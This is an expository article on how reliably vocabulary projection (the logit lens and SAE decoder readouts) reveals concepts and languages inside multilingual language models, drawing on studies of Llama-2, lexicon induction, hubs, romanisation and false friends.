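# How reliable vocabulary projection is for reading features in multilingual language models

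## What vocabulary projection computes and what it assumes

Vocabulary projection is a technique for reading a language model's internal numbers as words. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and only its last step turns such a list into scores for the pieces of text it could produce next. Vocabulary projection applies that last step directly to a list from an earlier point in the computation and ranks the scores. The result is a token readout, a list of words and word fragments with the highest-scoring first. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts. It is popular partly because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, it needs no labelled data or additional training.

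Readouts from a multilingual model can show English words while the model is writing in another language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B the start of a French sentence about a boat. The model continued in French, producing the nouns *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Readouts from its inner layers showed "water", "lake" and "sun" for these nouns, but no English equivalents for grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. Schut and colleagues concluded that the model makes its key choices in a space close to English, an idea known as the English pivot. Whether the readouts support that conclusion depends on what the multiplication behind them measures.

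### From text to token scores

Before a model can process a text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. All tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 151,936 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, 201,088 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 256,000 for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

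The model swaps each token for a vector, an ordered list of numbers that it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Its length is the same at every layer: 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2,880 in GPT-OSS-120B. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, so that for a whole layer

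h(next) = h + F(h)

where F(h) stands for everything the layer adds. The running vector that all layers read from and add to is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, and its value at any depth is the original embedding plus all the updates so far. What one layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it.

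After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, with as many numbers as the hidden state. The model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in a token's row and adds up the products to get that token's score, called its logit. Miyashita notes that normalisation discards the hidden state's magnitude, so only its direction determines which tokens score highest. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable.

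Training shapes the rows of the unembedding matrix to predict the next token, so they are not quite dictionary entries. Elhage and colleagues considered a model with no layers, in which each token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. The best such a model can do is predict which token usually follows the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". The unembedding matrix therefore does not simply reverse the embedding matrix.

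The rows also encode more than meaning. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 99 tokens for every dimension of its hidden state, so the rows have to share directions. Miyashita used singular value decomposition to find the dominant axes of the matrix and listed the tokens that scored highest along each. Several of the most tightly clustered groups consisted of Korean characters that shared little besides their script. A hidden state that points partly along such an axis raises the scores of tokens from a whole writing system.

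### The logit lens

A hidden state halfway up the stack has the same length as one at the top, so nothing in the arithmetic prevents a researcher from sending it through the final step early:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is an intermediate hidden state and norm is the model's own final normalisation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who applied it to every layer of OpenAI's early model GPT-2. The predictions moved more or less steadily towards the model's final answer through successive layers.

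Belrose and colleagues also wrote out what the shortcut drops. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the model's real output can be written in terms of any intermediate state:

output = softmax(W_U norm(h + sum of all later updates))

The logit lens sets that sum to zero, so it returns the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. The method can work because each layer adds to the model's state instead of replacing it. If a middle layer writes a component that points towards the unembedding matrix's row for "water", and no later layer disturbs it, the component still points there when it reaches the matrix. A network that overwrote its state at each layer, or rotated it to a new set of axes, could compute the same outputs but yield gibberish under the lens.

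### An example with three axes

A toy model can illustrate the arithmetic. Its hidden states have only three numbers, which measure "large", "English" and "Chinese", and its vocabulary has only three tokens, "big", 大 (Chinese for "big") and "small". The example omits normalisation. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0.5, 0.2), and then the Chinese coordinate alone rises to 0.8.

| Token | Row in W_U | Logit for (3, 0.5, 0.2) | Probability | Logit for (3, 0.5, 0.8) | Probability |
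|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | (1, 1, 0) | 3.5 | 57.4% | 3.5 | 42.5% |
| 大 | (1, 0, 1) | 3.2 | 42.5% | 3.8 | 57.4% |
| small | (−1, 1, 0) | −2.5 | 0.1% | −2.5 | 0.1% |

In the original state, "big" scores 3.5 and leads 大 by 0.3. The "large" axis, which the two words share, supplies 3 of the 3.5 points, and the English coordinate supplies the other 0.5. Raising the Chinese coordinate by 0.6 is enough to put 大 first. The concept coordinate is 3 in both cases, so the top token changes from English to Chinese while the content stays the same. An observer who saw only the top token in the original state might report that the model is working in English.

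Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and nobody labels them in advance. But as in the example, each logit is a single sum, so the ranking does not show which parts of the state contributed to each logit.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A hidden state combines many kinds of information, including the subject, the language and the grammar of the sentence so far, and researchers often want to read one kind at a time. A feature is a direction in the model's activation space, the space in which hidden states lie, that researchers take to stand for one concept or function. Single neurons are rarely suitable for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because models appear to store more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition.

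The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay fixed. It works in two steps:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder W_enc turns the hidden state h into a list of activations a, one for each feature, using a non-linear function σ that leaves most of them at zero. The decoder W_dec rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ from the nonzero activations; b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. In the standard form, training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, which pushes the network to represent each state with few features. Zhang and colleagues put the typical number of features at 16 to 128 times the length of the hidden state, which would be roughly 37,000 to 295,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

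Each feature has a decoder direction d, the vector added to the rebuilt hidden state when the feature is active. Because d has the same dimension as a hidden state, it can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix W_U, and the product W_U d gives one score per token. Zhang and colleagues cite a feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food", which suggests the label "food". The informal research post *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* uses the whole distribution of these scores, including its spread and skew, not just the top tokens.

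A feature has one fixed readout, while a hidden state's readout changes with every prompt. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stronger activation multiplies all of the feature's token scores by the same number, so their order stays the same. In the three-axis model, a feature that wrote exactly (1, 0, 0), pure largeness, would give "big" and 大 a score of 1 each. If the SAE had learned (1, 0.2, 0) instead, "big" would score 1.2 and 大 would score 1, and a researcher who looked only at the top token would label a nearly language-neutral feature with an English word.

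The decoder direction also describes only what the feature adds to the residual stream; the encoder determines when the feature activates. Lee and colleagues compared the top 25 tokens in the decoder readout with the tokens on which the feature was most active in real sentences. The readout list included between 1% and 12% of those tokens, depending on the model.

### What has to hold for a reading to be right

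The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it used the same coordinates as the final state. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it adjusts the unembedding matrix to read only the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for several models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the OPT model, the top token was often just the input token.

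They also measured a bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Over a large sample of text, the lens gave some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer did, and for most layers the gap between the two average distributions was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias that large, a word can rank high in a readout because the lens gives it extra probability whatever the text.

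Belrose and colleagues suggested several reasons why the lens can fail. Later layers may add a constant amount on average to the hidden state, which the model relies on but the lens leaves out. A few dimensions have very large values at some layers and not at others. Even without those dimensions, the overall shape of the distribution of hidden states gradually changes from layer to layer.

More recent work repeats the warning, but mainly for earlier layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) attributes unreliable readouts to intermediate features that may occupy different subspaces from the final layer's outputs. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers, where the researchers could recognise romanised word fragments by eye. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a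 study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports more favourably that the logit lens was quite useful in practice. Over the last several layers, it agreed closely with a corrected or "fitted" lens, which transforms the hidden state with a map estimated from text before projecting it, but the two diverged in earlier layers.

Mismatched coordinates can produce a readout that is plausible but misleading. Suppose an early layer of the three-axis model stored largeness in the position that the unembedding matrix treats as "Chinese", and vice versa. It would then store the state (3, 0.5, 0.2) as (0.2, 0.5, 3), and the lens would return 大 with 88% probability. This would name the right concept but suggest a strongly Chinese state, when the true Chinese coordinate is 0.2.

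Vocabulary projection also assumes that the concept has its own token, since it can return only tokens in the vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model will read. The concept appears as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. If 大 is removed from the invented vocabulary, "big" gets more than 99% of the probability, however large the Chinese coordinate is. Even when the token exists, it may not show which language the model is using. Schut and colleagues could not tell whether "water" in a Dutch sentence was the Dutch word or the English one, because the two are spelled the same.

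The strongest assumption is that a high score means the model uses the concept. A feature can affect the output directly, by staying in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix converts it into token scores, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. The logit lens captures only the direct route. Lee and colleagues measured how much that matters in four small models. They took 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", forced a feature on at several strengths, and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The feature's top 25 tokens under the logit lens included about 6% of those tokens in Gemma-3-270M and 13% in GPT-2 Small, with the other two models in between. Random overlap would be well under 0.1%, so the logit lens does carry information about the feature's effect. The test is also strict, because a near-synonym or a different capitalisation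 counts as a miss. Still, the logit lens missed most of the tokens the feature promoted, and a version of the method that included indirect effects reached only 9% to 15%.

Vocabulary projection can also miss information that the model uses. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for information that layers pass to one another. Information stored there may strongly affect the computation while barely changing any token's score. A word's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept at that point.

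### Concept, language and behaviour

Researchers use token readouts to support three claims: that a concept is present in a state, that the state is in a certain language, and that the language model will act on what the state contains. The three-axis model shows why one list of words should not be treated as evidence for all three, even though it can seem to support them all.

To measure the concept, we can compare "big" with "small". Their rows differ only on the "large" axis, so the 6-point gap between their logits is twice the concept coordinate and does not depend on language. To measure the language, we can compare "big" with 大, whose rows agree on "large". The gap between their logits is the English coordinate minus the Chinese one, which is 0.3 before the change and −0.3 after it. The top token does not separate concept from language because both affect which token ranks first. In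 a real vocabulary, no two words differ along only one axis. Frequency, spelling and script also affect the rows, so a researcher has to choose many words on each side and hope that the unwanted differences cancel. Even a sound result about concepts has limits, since a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them.

Neither comparison determines the model's output, because the later layers still have to update the state. An update of (0, 0, 0.6) would turn the first state in the table into the second, and an update of (−3, 0, 0) would remove the concept and leave "big" and "small" tied. The French sentence about the boat is a real example, in which "water" indicated the subject of the next word well but was not the word itself.

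The readout also depends on the depth of the layer. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Partway through the word "crookedly", a fitted lens returned "orange", which was unrelated to the sentence, across a range of earlier layers. In the final layers it returned "edly", the next token. To find out whether a word like "orange" influences behaviour, a researcher has to alter that part of the state and see whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore class vocabulary projection as correlational evidence, and *The Latin Substrate* treats its readouts as a sign of what can be decoded and makes no direct claim about cause.

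## Deciding which tokens count as a concept and as a language

The tokens in a readout are not labeled by concept or language. An analyst who sees "water" near the top has to decide that it stands for the concept of water and that it is English, and both decisions are dictionary look-ups. Researchers often start with a concept instead, list the words for it in each language, find the matching tokens and add up their probabilities. Analysts with different lists can then reach different conclusions about the same hidden state. Researchers who build bilingual dictionaries by computer have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade, and several of their difficulties also arise in token readouts.

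### Translation as a search for neighbours

Bilingual lexicon induction is the task of finding word translations automatically. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017) starts from two sets of word vectors, each trained on text in one language. Within each set, words that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors. The axes of the two vector spaces are unrelated, but words are arranged similarly in both, so a single linear map can align one space with the other.

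To find the map, the standard method takes about 5,000 known translation pairs. It puts the vectors of the source words in a matrix X and those of their translations in a matrix Y, and looks for the matrix W that brings the two closest together:

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖

If W may only rotate or reflect the space, this is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution, UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. Conneau and colleagues also learned W without the known pairs. They trained it against a second network, itself trained to distinguish mapped source words from real target words, then solved the Procrustes problem using the most reliable matches as a dictionary.

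Once the spaces are aligned, the program multiplies a source word's vector by W and ranks all target words by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. The usual score is precision at k, the share of source words with a correct translation among the first k results. If a word has several translations, Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023), in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, count any of them as correct. Conneau and colleagues reached 66.2% accuracy from English to Italian with vocabularies of 200,000 words, so about a third of the answers were wrong even in spaces aligned for translation.

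Vocabulary projection resembles the retrieval step, with the rows of the unembedding matrix as the candidates. But the logit lens uses the hidden state's coordinates as they are, without an alignment step. It also compares vectors by their dot product, which depends on the length of each row as well as its direction. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the rows of Llama-2-70B's unembedding matrix have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. A token whose row is one standard deviation longer than average therefore gets a logit about 15% larger than a token with an average-length row at the same angle to the hidden state.

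A dictionary program also searches only the target language, while a readout ranks the tokens of all languages together. In *Discovering Bilingual Lexicons in Polyglot Word Embeddings*, KhudaBukhsh, Palakodety and Mitchell (2020) trained a single set of word vectors on mixed English and Spanish text. The nearest neighbours of the Spanish *lucha* ("fight") were other Spanish words, such as *luchar* and *combatir*, and "fight" was not among the first 1,000. When they restricted the search to English words, "fight" came first. The vectors had encoded the translation, but shared language affected the full ranking more than shared meaning did. An analyst who wants to know which concept a state contains can likewise rank the tokens of each language separately.

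A look-up can also miss translations that a model is able to produce. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested mBERT, an early multilingual model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. When they searched for the closest neighbours of an English word's vector, the correct translation came first in 3.6% of cases and appeared in the top ten in 24.4%. When they instead gave mBERT a sentence of the form "The word X in language Y is ___", the correct translation came first in 44.9% and appeared in the top ten in 70.3%. Most of the translation knowledge was available only after the model had processed a sentence.

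### Hubs and how to correct for them

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs arise because distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points, though it has little in common with them. In a translation program, a hub displaces the correct answers for many source words.

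Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the score of words in crowded regions:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here x is the source word and y is a candidate translation. The term r_T(Wx) is the average cosine similarity between the mapped source word and its K nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine similarity between the candidate and its K nearest mapped source words. A hub has a high r_S because many source words lie close to it.

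Suppose the German *Hund* has a cosine of 0.63 with the hub "animal" and 0.60 with "dog". Plain retrieval returns "animal". If r_S is 0.62 for "animal" and 0.50 for "dog", the corrected scores before subtracting r_T are 0.64 and 0.70, so "dog" ranks first. Subtracting r_T doesn't change the ranking because it is the same for every candidate, so *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding by Multilingual Neural Language Models* (2018) omits it when ranking translations. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, still uses the correction, with K = 10.

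In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) give a reason not to apply the same correction to token readouts automatically. They ran five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and recorded the ten most probable next tokens for each passage. They counted a token as a hub if it made the top ten for at least 100 passages. Every model had hubs, including at least one token that made the top ten for more than 10,000 passages.

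These hubs were mostly tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break. The more frequent a token was in a text collection, the more often it made the top ten there. For the model Pythia on the varied collection Pile10k, the rank correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies in that collection, but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books. The model had therefore adjusted its predictions to the kind of text it was given. Pythia's top predictions on Pile10k were also more accurate when they were hubs (39% correct) than when they were other tokens (28%).

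Nielsen and colleagues also proved that the usual cause of harmful hubs, distances becoming nearly equal, cannot affect next-token probabilities unless those probabilities approach a uniform distribution. A correction such as CSLS would therefore penalise final-layer tokens for fitting many contexts, which is often why the model predicts them. But a frequent token is still weak evidence of the concept in a particular hidden state. A better check compares a token's probability with its probability in readouts from unrelated prompts. If "water" is in the top ten for three of a thousand unrelated prompts and "the" is in the top ten for four hundred, finding "water" in a readout's top ten is much more informative than finding "the".

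The finding has limits for multilingual work. The text was mainly English, so the experiment does not show which frequent tokens become hubs when a model processes Hindi or French. It also covered only the model's own prediction step. Belrose and colleagues found with GPT-Neo-2.7B that the logit lens can favour some tokens at intermediate layers regardless of the text, and these tokens need not be sensible guesses.

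Harmful hubs do appear when an analyst compares rows of the unembedding matrix with one another, for example to collect tokens similar to "water". Pythia's top hubs there were line breaks followed by long runs of spaces, and Mistral-7B's included the Russian words for "October", "February" and "September". An analyst who trusted such a search could add Russian month names to lists for unrelated concepts and then mistakenly find Russian in the readouts. Nielsen and colleagues recommend a hub correction for such comparisons.

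### From a word to a set of tokens

Even with a good dictionary, an analyst has to convert words into tokens. The model may begin "flower" with the whole word or with a fragment, so counting only the token "flower" could miss part of its probability. Wendler and colleagues, who were investigating whether Llama-2 uses English internally, defined START(w) as the set of vocabulary tokens that can begin the word w, and added up their probabilities:

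P(language) = sum of P(next token = t) for all t in START(w)

For "flower", the set contains "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", including versions with a leading space. For the Chinese word 花, it contains the character itself and a token for its first byte. Computers store most Chinese characters as three bytes, and a tokenizer can represent a character as separate bytes when it has no token for it. The first byte of 花 is shared by 4,096 Chinese characters, including 虎 ("tiger") and 车 ("car"). Likewise, "f" can begin "fire" or "father". The total is therefore the probability of all tokens that could begin the word, which may be far more than the probability the model assigns to the word itself.

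The same token can also count for two languages. English *flower* and French *fleur* both begin with "f" and "fl", so a 20% probability on "f" adds 20 points to both the English and French totals. To avoid this, Wendler and colleagues discarded words that share an opening token with their English translation, such as *photographier*, which shares "photo" with "photograph". This makes the comparison cleaner but less representative, because the remaining French words are the ones that look least like English.

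START sets also differ in size. A few extra tokens matter because short tokens begin many common words and can have high probabilities for reasons unrelated to the concept. If all 32,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary were equally likely, each extra token would add only about 0.003%. One control is to swap the lists, for example by measuring the probability of the "flower" set on prompts about mountains, and treat the result as background.

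Languages also differ greatly in how many of their words have their own token. The following counts come from the word lists that Wendler and colleagues used with Llama-2.

| Language | Words in the list | Words with a single token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

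The Chinese figure is 100% because the researchers chose only single-token words. For most of the Russian and Estonian words, a readout can show only the first fragment, while the English translation may appear whole. A person reading the list will recognise the English word more easily than the fragment, even if both have the same probability. Wendler and colleagues noted that English seemed less prominent where a language had suitable tokens of its own.

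Leaving out words longer than one token is simple but can exclude most of a dictionary. Gonen and colleagues began with 1,016 concepts and kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, which left 452 for Spanish and 42 for Korean. Li and colleagues criticised this approach because a one-token look-up can never return a longer word, and they had models write out the full translation instead. That solves the problem for a model's answers, but an intermediate hidden state gives only one distribution over single tokens. To follow a longer word, an analyst has to read the states at successive positions as the model writes it.

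The analyst must also decide which synonyms to list. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found both *aman* and *shanti* in romanised Hindi as translations of "peace", and *dharam*, *mazhab* and *jaat* for "religion". An analyst who lists only *shanti* may wrongly conclude that the concept is absent if *aman* ranks higher in the readout. But each synonym adds its own opening tokens, so a language with a fuller dictionary gets a larger total. It is safer to fix the lists before looking at any readouts, with about the same number of words per language, and to report whether the result holds without the synonyms.

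### Scripts and romanised words

A token's script narrows down its language only if few languages use that script. Gonen and colleagues gave mBERT an English word and its translation and left the name of the language blank. The model predicted Greek correctly in 98.6% of cases and Russian in 94.3%, but Dutch in only 31.5% and Danish in 23.1%. It mostly confused related languages, and it guessed languages with a lot of training text, such as German and French, too often. An analyst or program labeling tokens by language has the same difficulty and less information, because a readout shows word fragments without their translations.

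Latin letters in the readout of a Hindi or Tamil task are not necessarily English either. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers sometimes favour the target word spelled in Latin letters before the model produces it in its native script. They called this latent romanisation. When Llama-2-7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, the logit lens showed fragments of *darwaza*, such as "w" and "aza", at layers 20 to 29. When Llama-2-13B translated "flower" into Malayalam, the readouts included "push", the beginning of *pushpam*. An analyst who knew only English would have read this as the verb "push" and got both the language and the concept wrong.

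To measure latent romanisation, Saji and colleagues romanised each target word and looked for pieces of it in the last ten layers. They accepted the whole romanised word or any opening part at the first step of writing the word, any part at middle steps, and the whole word or any ending at the last step. A piece counted if the logit lens gave it a probability above 10%. They found latent romanisation in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. In most of these languages, such pieces appeared in no more than 1% of cases at a given layer when the model was starting a word, and in up to 20% when it was finishing one.

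Romanisation is thus a real source of Latin-script tokens, though far from a constant intermediate step. The START(w) method checks only the beginning of a word, so it would miss most romanisation. The measurement also depends on the matching rule, because very short pieces such as "j" occur in many words. The 10% threshold removes weak matches, but a strong match for "j" may still not come from the Hindi word. Searching for the romanised pieces of an unrelated word would show how often such matches occur by chance.

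Using a single romanisation scheme can cause the opposite error. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found the Hindi word for "damage" spelled *nuksaan*, *nuqsaan* and *nuksan* in online comments. A model trained on such text may favour a spelling that the analyst's conversion program never produces. Saji and colleagues note that the native form is hard to read when a tokenizer breaks its script into bytes. The romanised form may therefore seem more dominant than it is.

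### Words that two languages spell alike

The English "gift" is a present, but the German *Gift* is poison. German capitalises its nouns, but so does English at the start of a sentence or in a title, so capital letters don't settle the matter. Suppose a readout gives "gift" a probability of 30%, "poison" 12%, "toxic" 5%, "present" 1% and *Geschenk* (German for "present") 1%. The totals depend on how the analyst classifies one token:

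| Treatment of "gift" | Present | Poison | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word for a present | 32% | 17% | 48% | 1% |
| German word for poison | 2% | 47% | 18% | 31% |
| Left out | 2% | 17% | 18% | 1% |

An analyst who assumes that "gift" is English will report a state about presents. The other tokens point to poison, and that reading holds whether the analyst counts "gift" as the German word for poison or leaves it out. The language is harder to determine. Leaving out "gift" makes the state look English, but it also removes the main German candidate. Adding German synonyms hardly helps, because *Toxin* has the same spelling in English and *toxisch* begins like "toxic". For this concept, the token list may be unable to separate the two languages. Assuming that "gift" is English would also affect a list of keywords for monitoring a model.

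Language models also have trouble with such words. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) asked five models whether an English word and a Spanish, French or German word had the same meaning. LLaMA-3 was right on 95% of cognates (related words with the same meaning and similar spelling) and 72% of translations with different spellings. It was right on only 25% of false friends (words with similar spellings but different meanings), below the 50% expected from guessing, and on 3% of English-German false friends with identical spellings. BLOOMZ was right on 90% of false friends, but only because it answered "different" for nearly every pair.

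The low scores suggest that the models relied on spelling, but the models may still have known the meanings. Asking a model to compare two identical strings makes "same" a likely answer. When Tanwar and colleagues instead asked for the meaning of one word in a named language, the models did no worse on misleading words than on others. The models' overall scores were still mediocre, between 48% and 65% on two-choice questions.

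Context strongly affected how LLaMA-3.1 interpreted words that resemble words in another language. In one test sentence, a "balón", Spanish for a ball, floated into the sky after slipping from someone's hand. The model usually recognised the language of such words, but in 66% of cases it gave the Spanish ones the meaning of their English lookalikes (here, "balloon"), which fit the rest of the sentence. Identifying a token's language therefore does not determine its concept.

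Shared spelling can also raise a token's probability without any shared meaning. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained small models on Dutch and English and varied whether words with identical spellings had one vector for both languages or a separate vector for each. One such word is *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. Words like this were easier for the model to predict than comparable Dutch words, but only when the two languages shared a vector. The main reason was frequency, since a shared vector is trained on the word's uses in both languages. By the same logic, "gift" may get a higher probability in readouts than words that belong to only one language.

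### The comparison with bilingual readers

In 2002, Ton Dijkstra and Walter van Heuven proposed the Bilingual Interactive Activation Plus model (BIA+), a well-known psychological account of how people handle such words. It assumes that bilinguals have a single mental dictionary for both languages. The written word "room" activates both the English word and the Dutch *room*, which means "cream", even when the reader is using only one language (Huynh and Rodrigues, 2025, *A multimodal multiplex of the mental lexicon for multilingual individuals*). The candidates compete until one wins. Labels mark each word's language but do not switch a language on or off, and a separate system takes the task into account when choosing a response.

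Multilingual language models partly resemble bilingual readers as BIA+ describes them. They too keep the words of all their languages in one vocabulary, and in the tests by Tanwar and colleagues, closer spelling helped with cognates and hurt with false friends, as BIA+ would predict. But people read false friends more slowly than ordinary words or at the same speed, while the models that Škrjanec and colleagues trained with shared vectors predicted them more easily than ordinary words. Only the version that shared vectors for cognates and kept them separate for false friends matched the human pattern. The researchers had to add that distinction by hand, because ordinary tokenizers do not make it.

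BIA+ also describes how people recognise a word they see, while a readout scores words the model might produce next. When "flower" and 花 both appear near the top of a readout, neither logit affects the other, because each is computed separately from the same hidden state. The tokens compete only in the softmax, and one language-neutral component can raise both logits at once, as in the three-axis example.

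## Reading the language of a hidden state

An analyst can use the logit lens with fixed lists of English and Chinese words to track how much probability each language receives at each layer. Researchers call the language with the most probability at a layer the latent language, although they infer it rather than observe it directly. The claim that multilingual models "think in English" comes largely from a few such experiments, and most of the later ones copy the design of the first.

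### The Llama-2 experiments

Wendler and colleagues tested whether Llama-2 passes through English when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. About 90% of the model's two trillion training tokens were English. Only 0.17% were German and 0.13% Chinese, though that still came to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens. They used all three model sizes, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively.

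Each prompt had one obvious next word. The translation prompts listed four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, gave a fifth word such as *fleur*, and stopped where its translation should begin. The repetition prompts used this layout with the same Chinese word on both sides. The cloze prompts gave two solved examples and then described a thing, such as a ball, without naming it. At the last token of each prompt, the researchers applied the logit lens to every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. Both words were single tokens, so their probabilities could be compared directly. For German, French and Russian answers, the researchers added up the probabilities of the tokens in START(w).

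In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and rose sharply over the last five layers. All three model sizes and the other output languages followed this pattern, except that when the model repeated a Chinese word, the Chinese and English probabilities rose together. When it repeated a word in the other languages, the English probability still rose first.

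For translation into Chinese by the largest model, Wendler and colleagues divided the layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a readout spreads its probability. It would be about 15 bits if 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the early readouts were close to random. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits corresponds to two to four equally likely tokens.

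Token energy measures how far a hidden state points towards the vocabulary at all:

token energy(h)² = average cos²(h, row of W_U) / average cos²(row, other row)

A state as close to the vocabulary as a typical token's own row would score 100%. The score stayed near 20% throughout the English phase and rose only when the model switched to Chinese. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore pointed in directions that barely affect the logit lens's output.

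This is why Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" shared by all languages, rather than concluding that the model first translates into English and then starts again from the English word. They proposed that English words lie closest to this space because the model saw so much English in training. In their view, English is a pivot only in a semantic sense. The low token energy fits this account but does not prove it, because a state that contained a complete English word along with much other information would also have low token energy.

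The three-axis model from the first section shows how an English word can be more probable than its Chinese equivalent even when the state has no English component. Suppose training has given "big" a slightly stronger concept component than 大, so that their rows are (1.1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A state of (3, 0, 0), which contains only largeness, gives logits of 3.3 for "big" and 3.0 for 大, so "big" is about 1.35 times as probable. A state of (10, 0, 0) gives logits of 11 and 10, so "big" is about 2.7 times as probable. The ratio grows as the concept gets stronger.

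### Content words in running text

Single-word prompts are a narrow test. Schut and colleagues instead had four models each generate 720 sentences of open-ended text and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the readouts from the inner layers. As in the French sentence about the boat, nouns and verbs often appeared in English, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B.

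The figures for Mandarin are the easiest to interpret, because a word in Chinese characters can't have the same spelling as its English translation:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share of English falls as the number of training languages rises. The number of languages cannot fully explain the differences between models, since Mixtral and Llama differed on French and German, which are well represented in the training data of both. Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but showed less English, which counts against Schut and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models may depend more on English because they have less room for separate representations.

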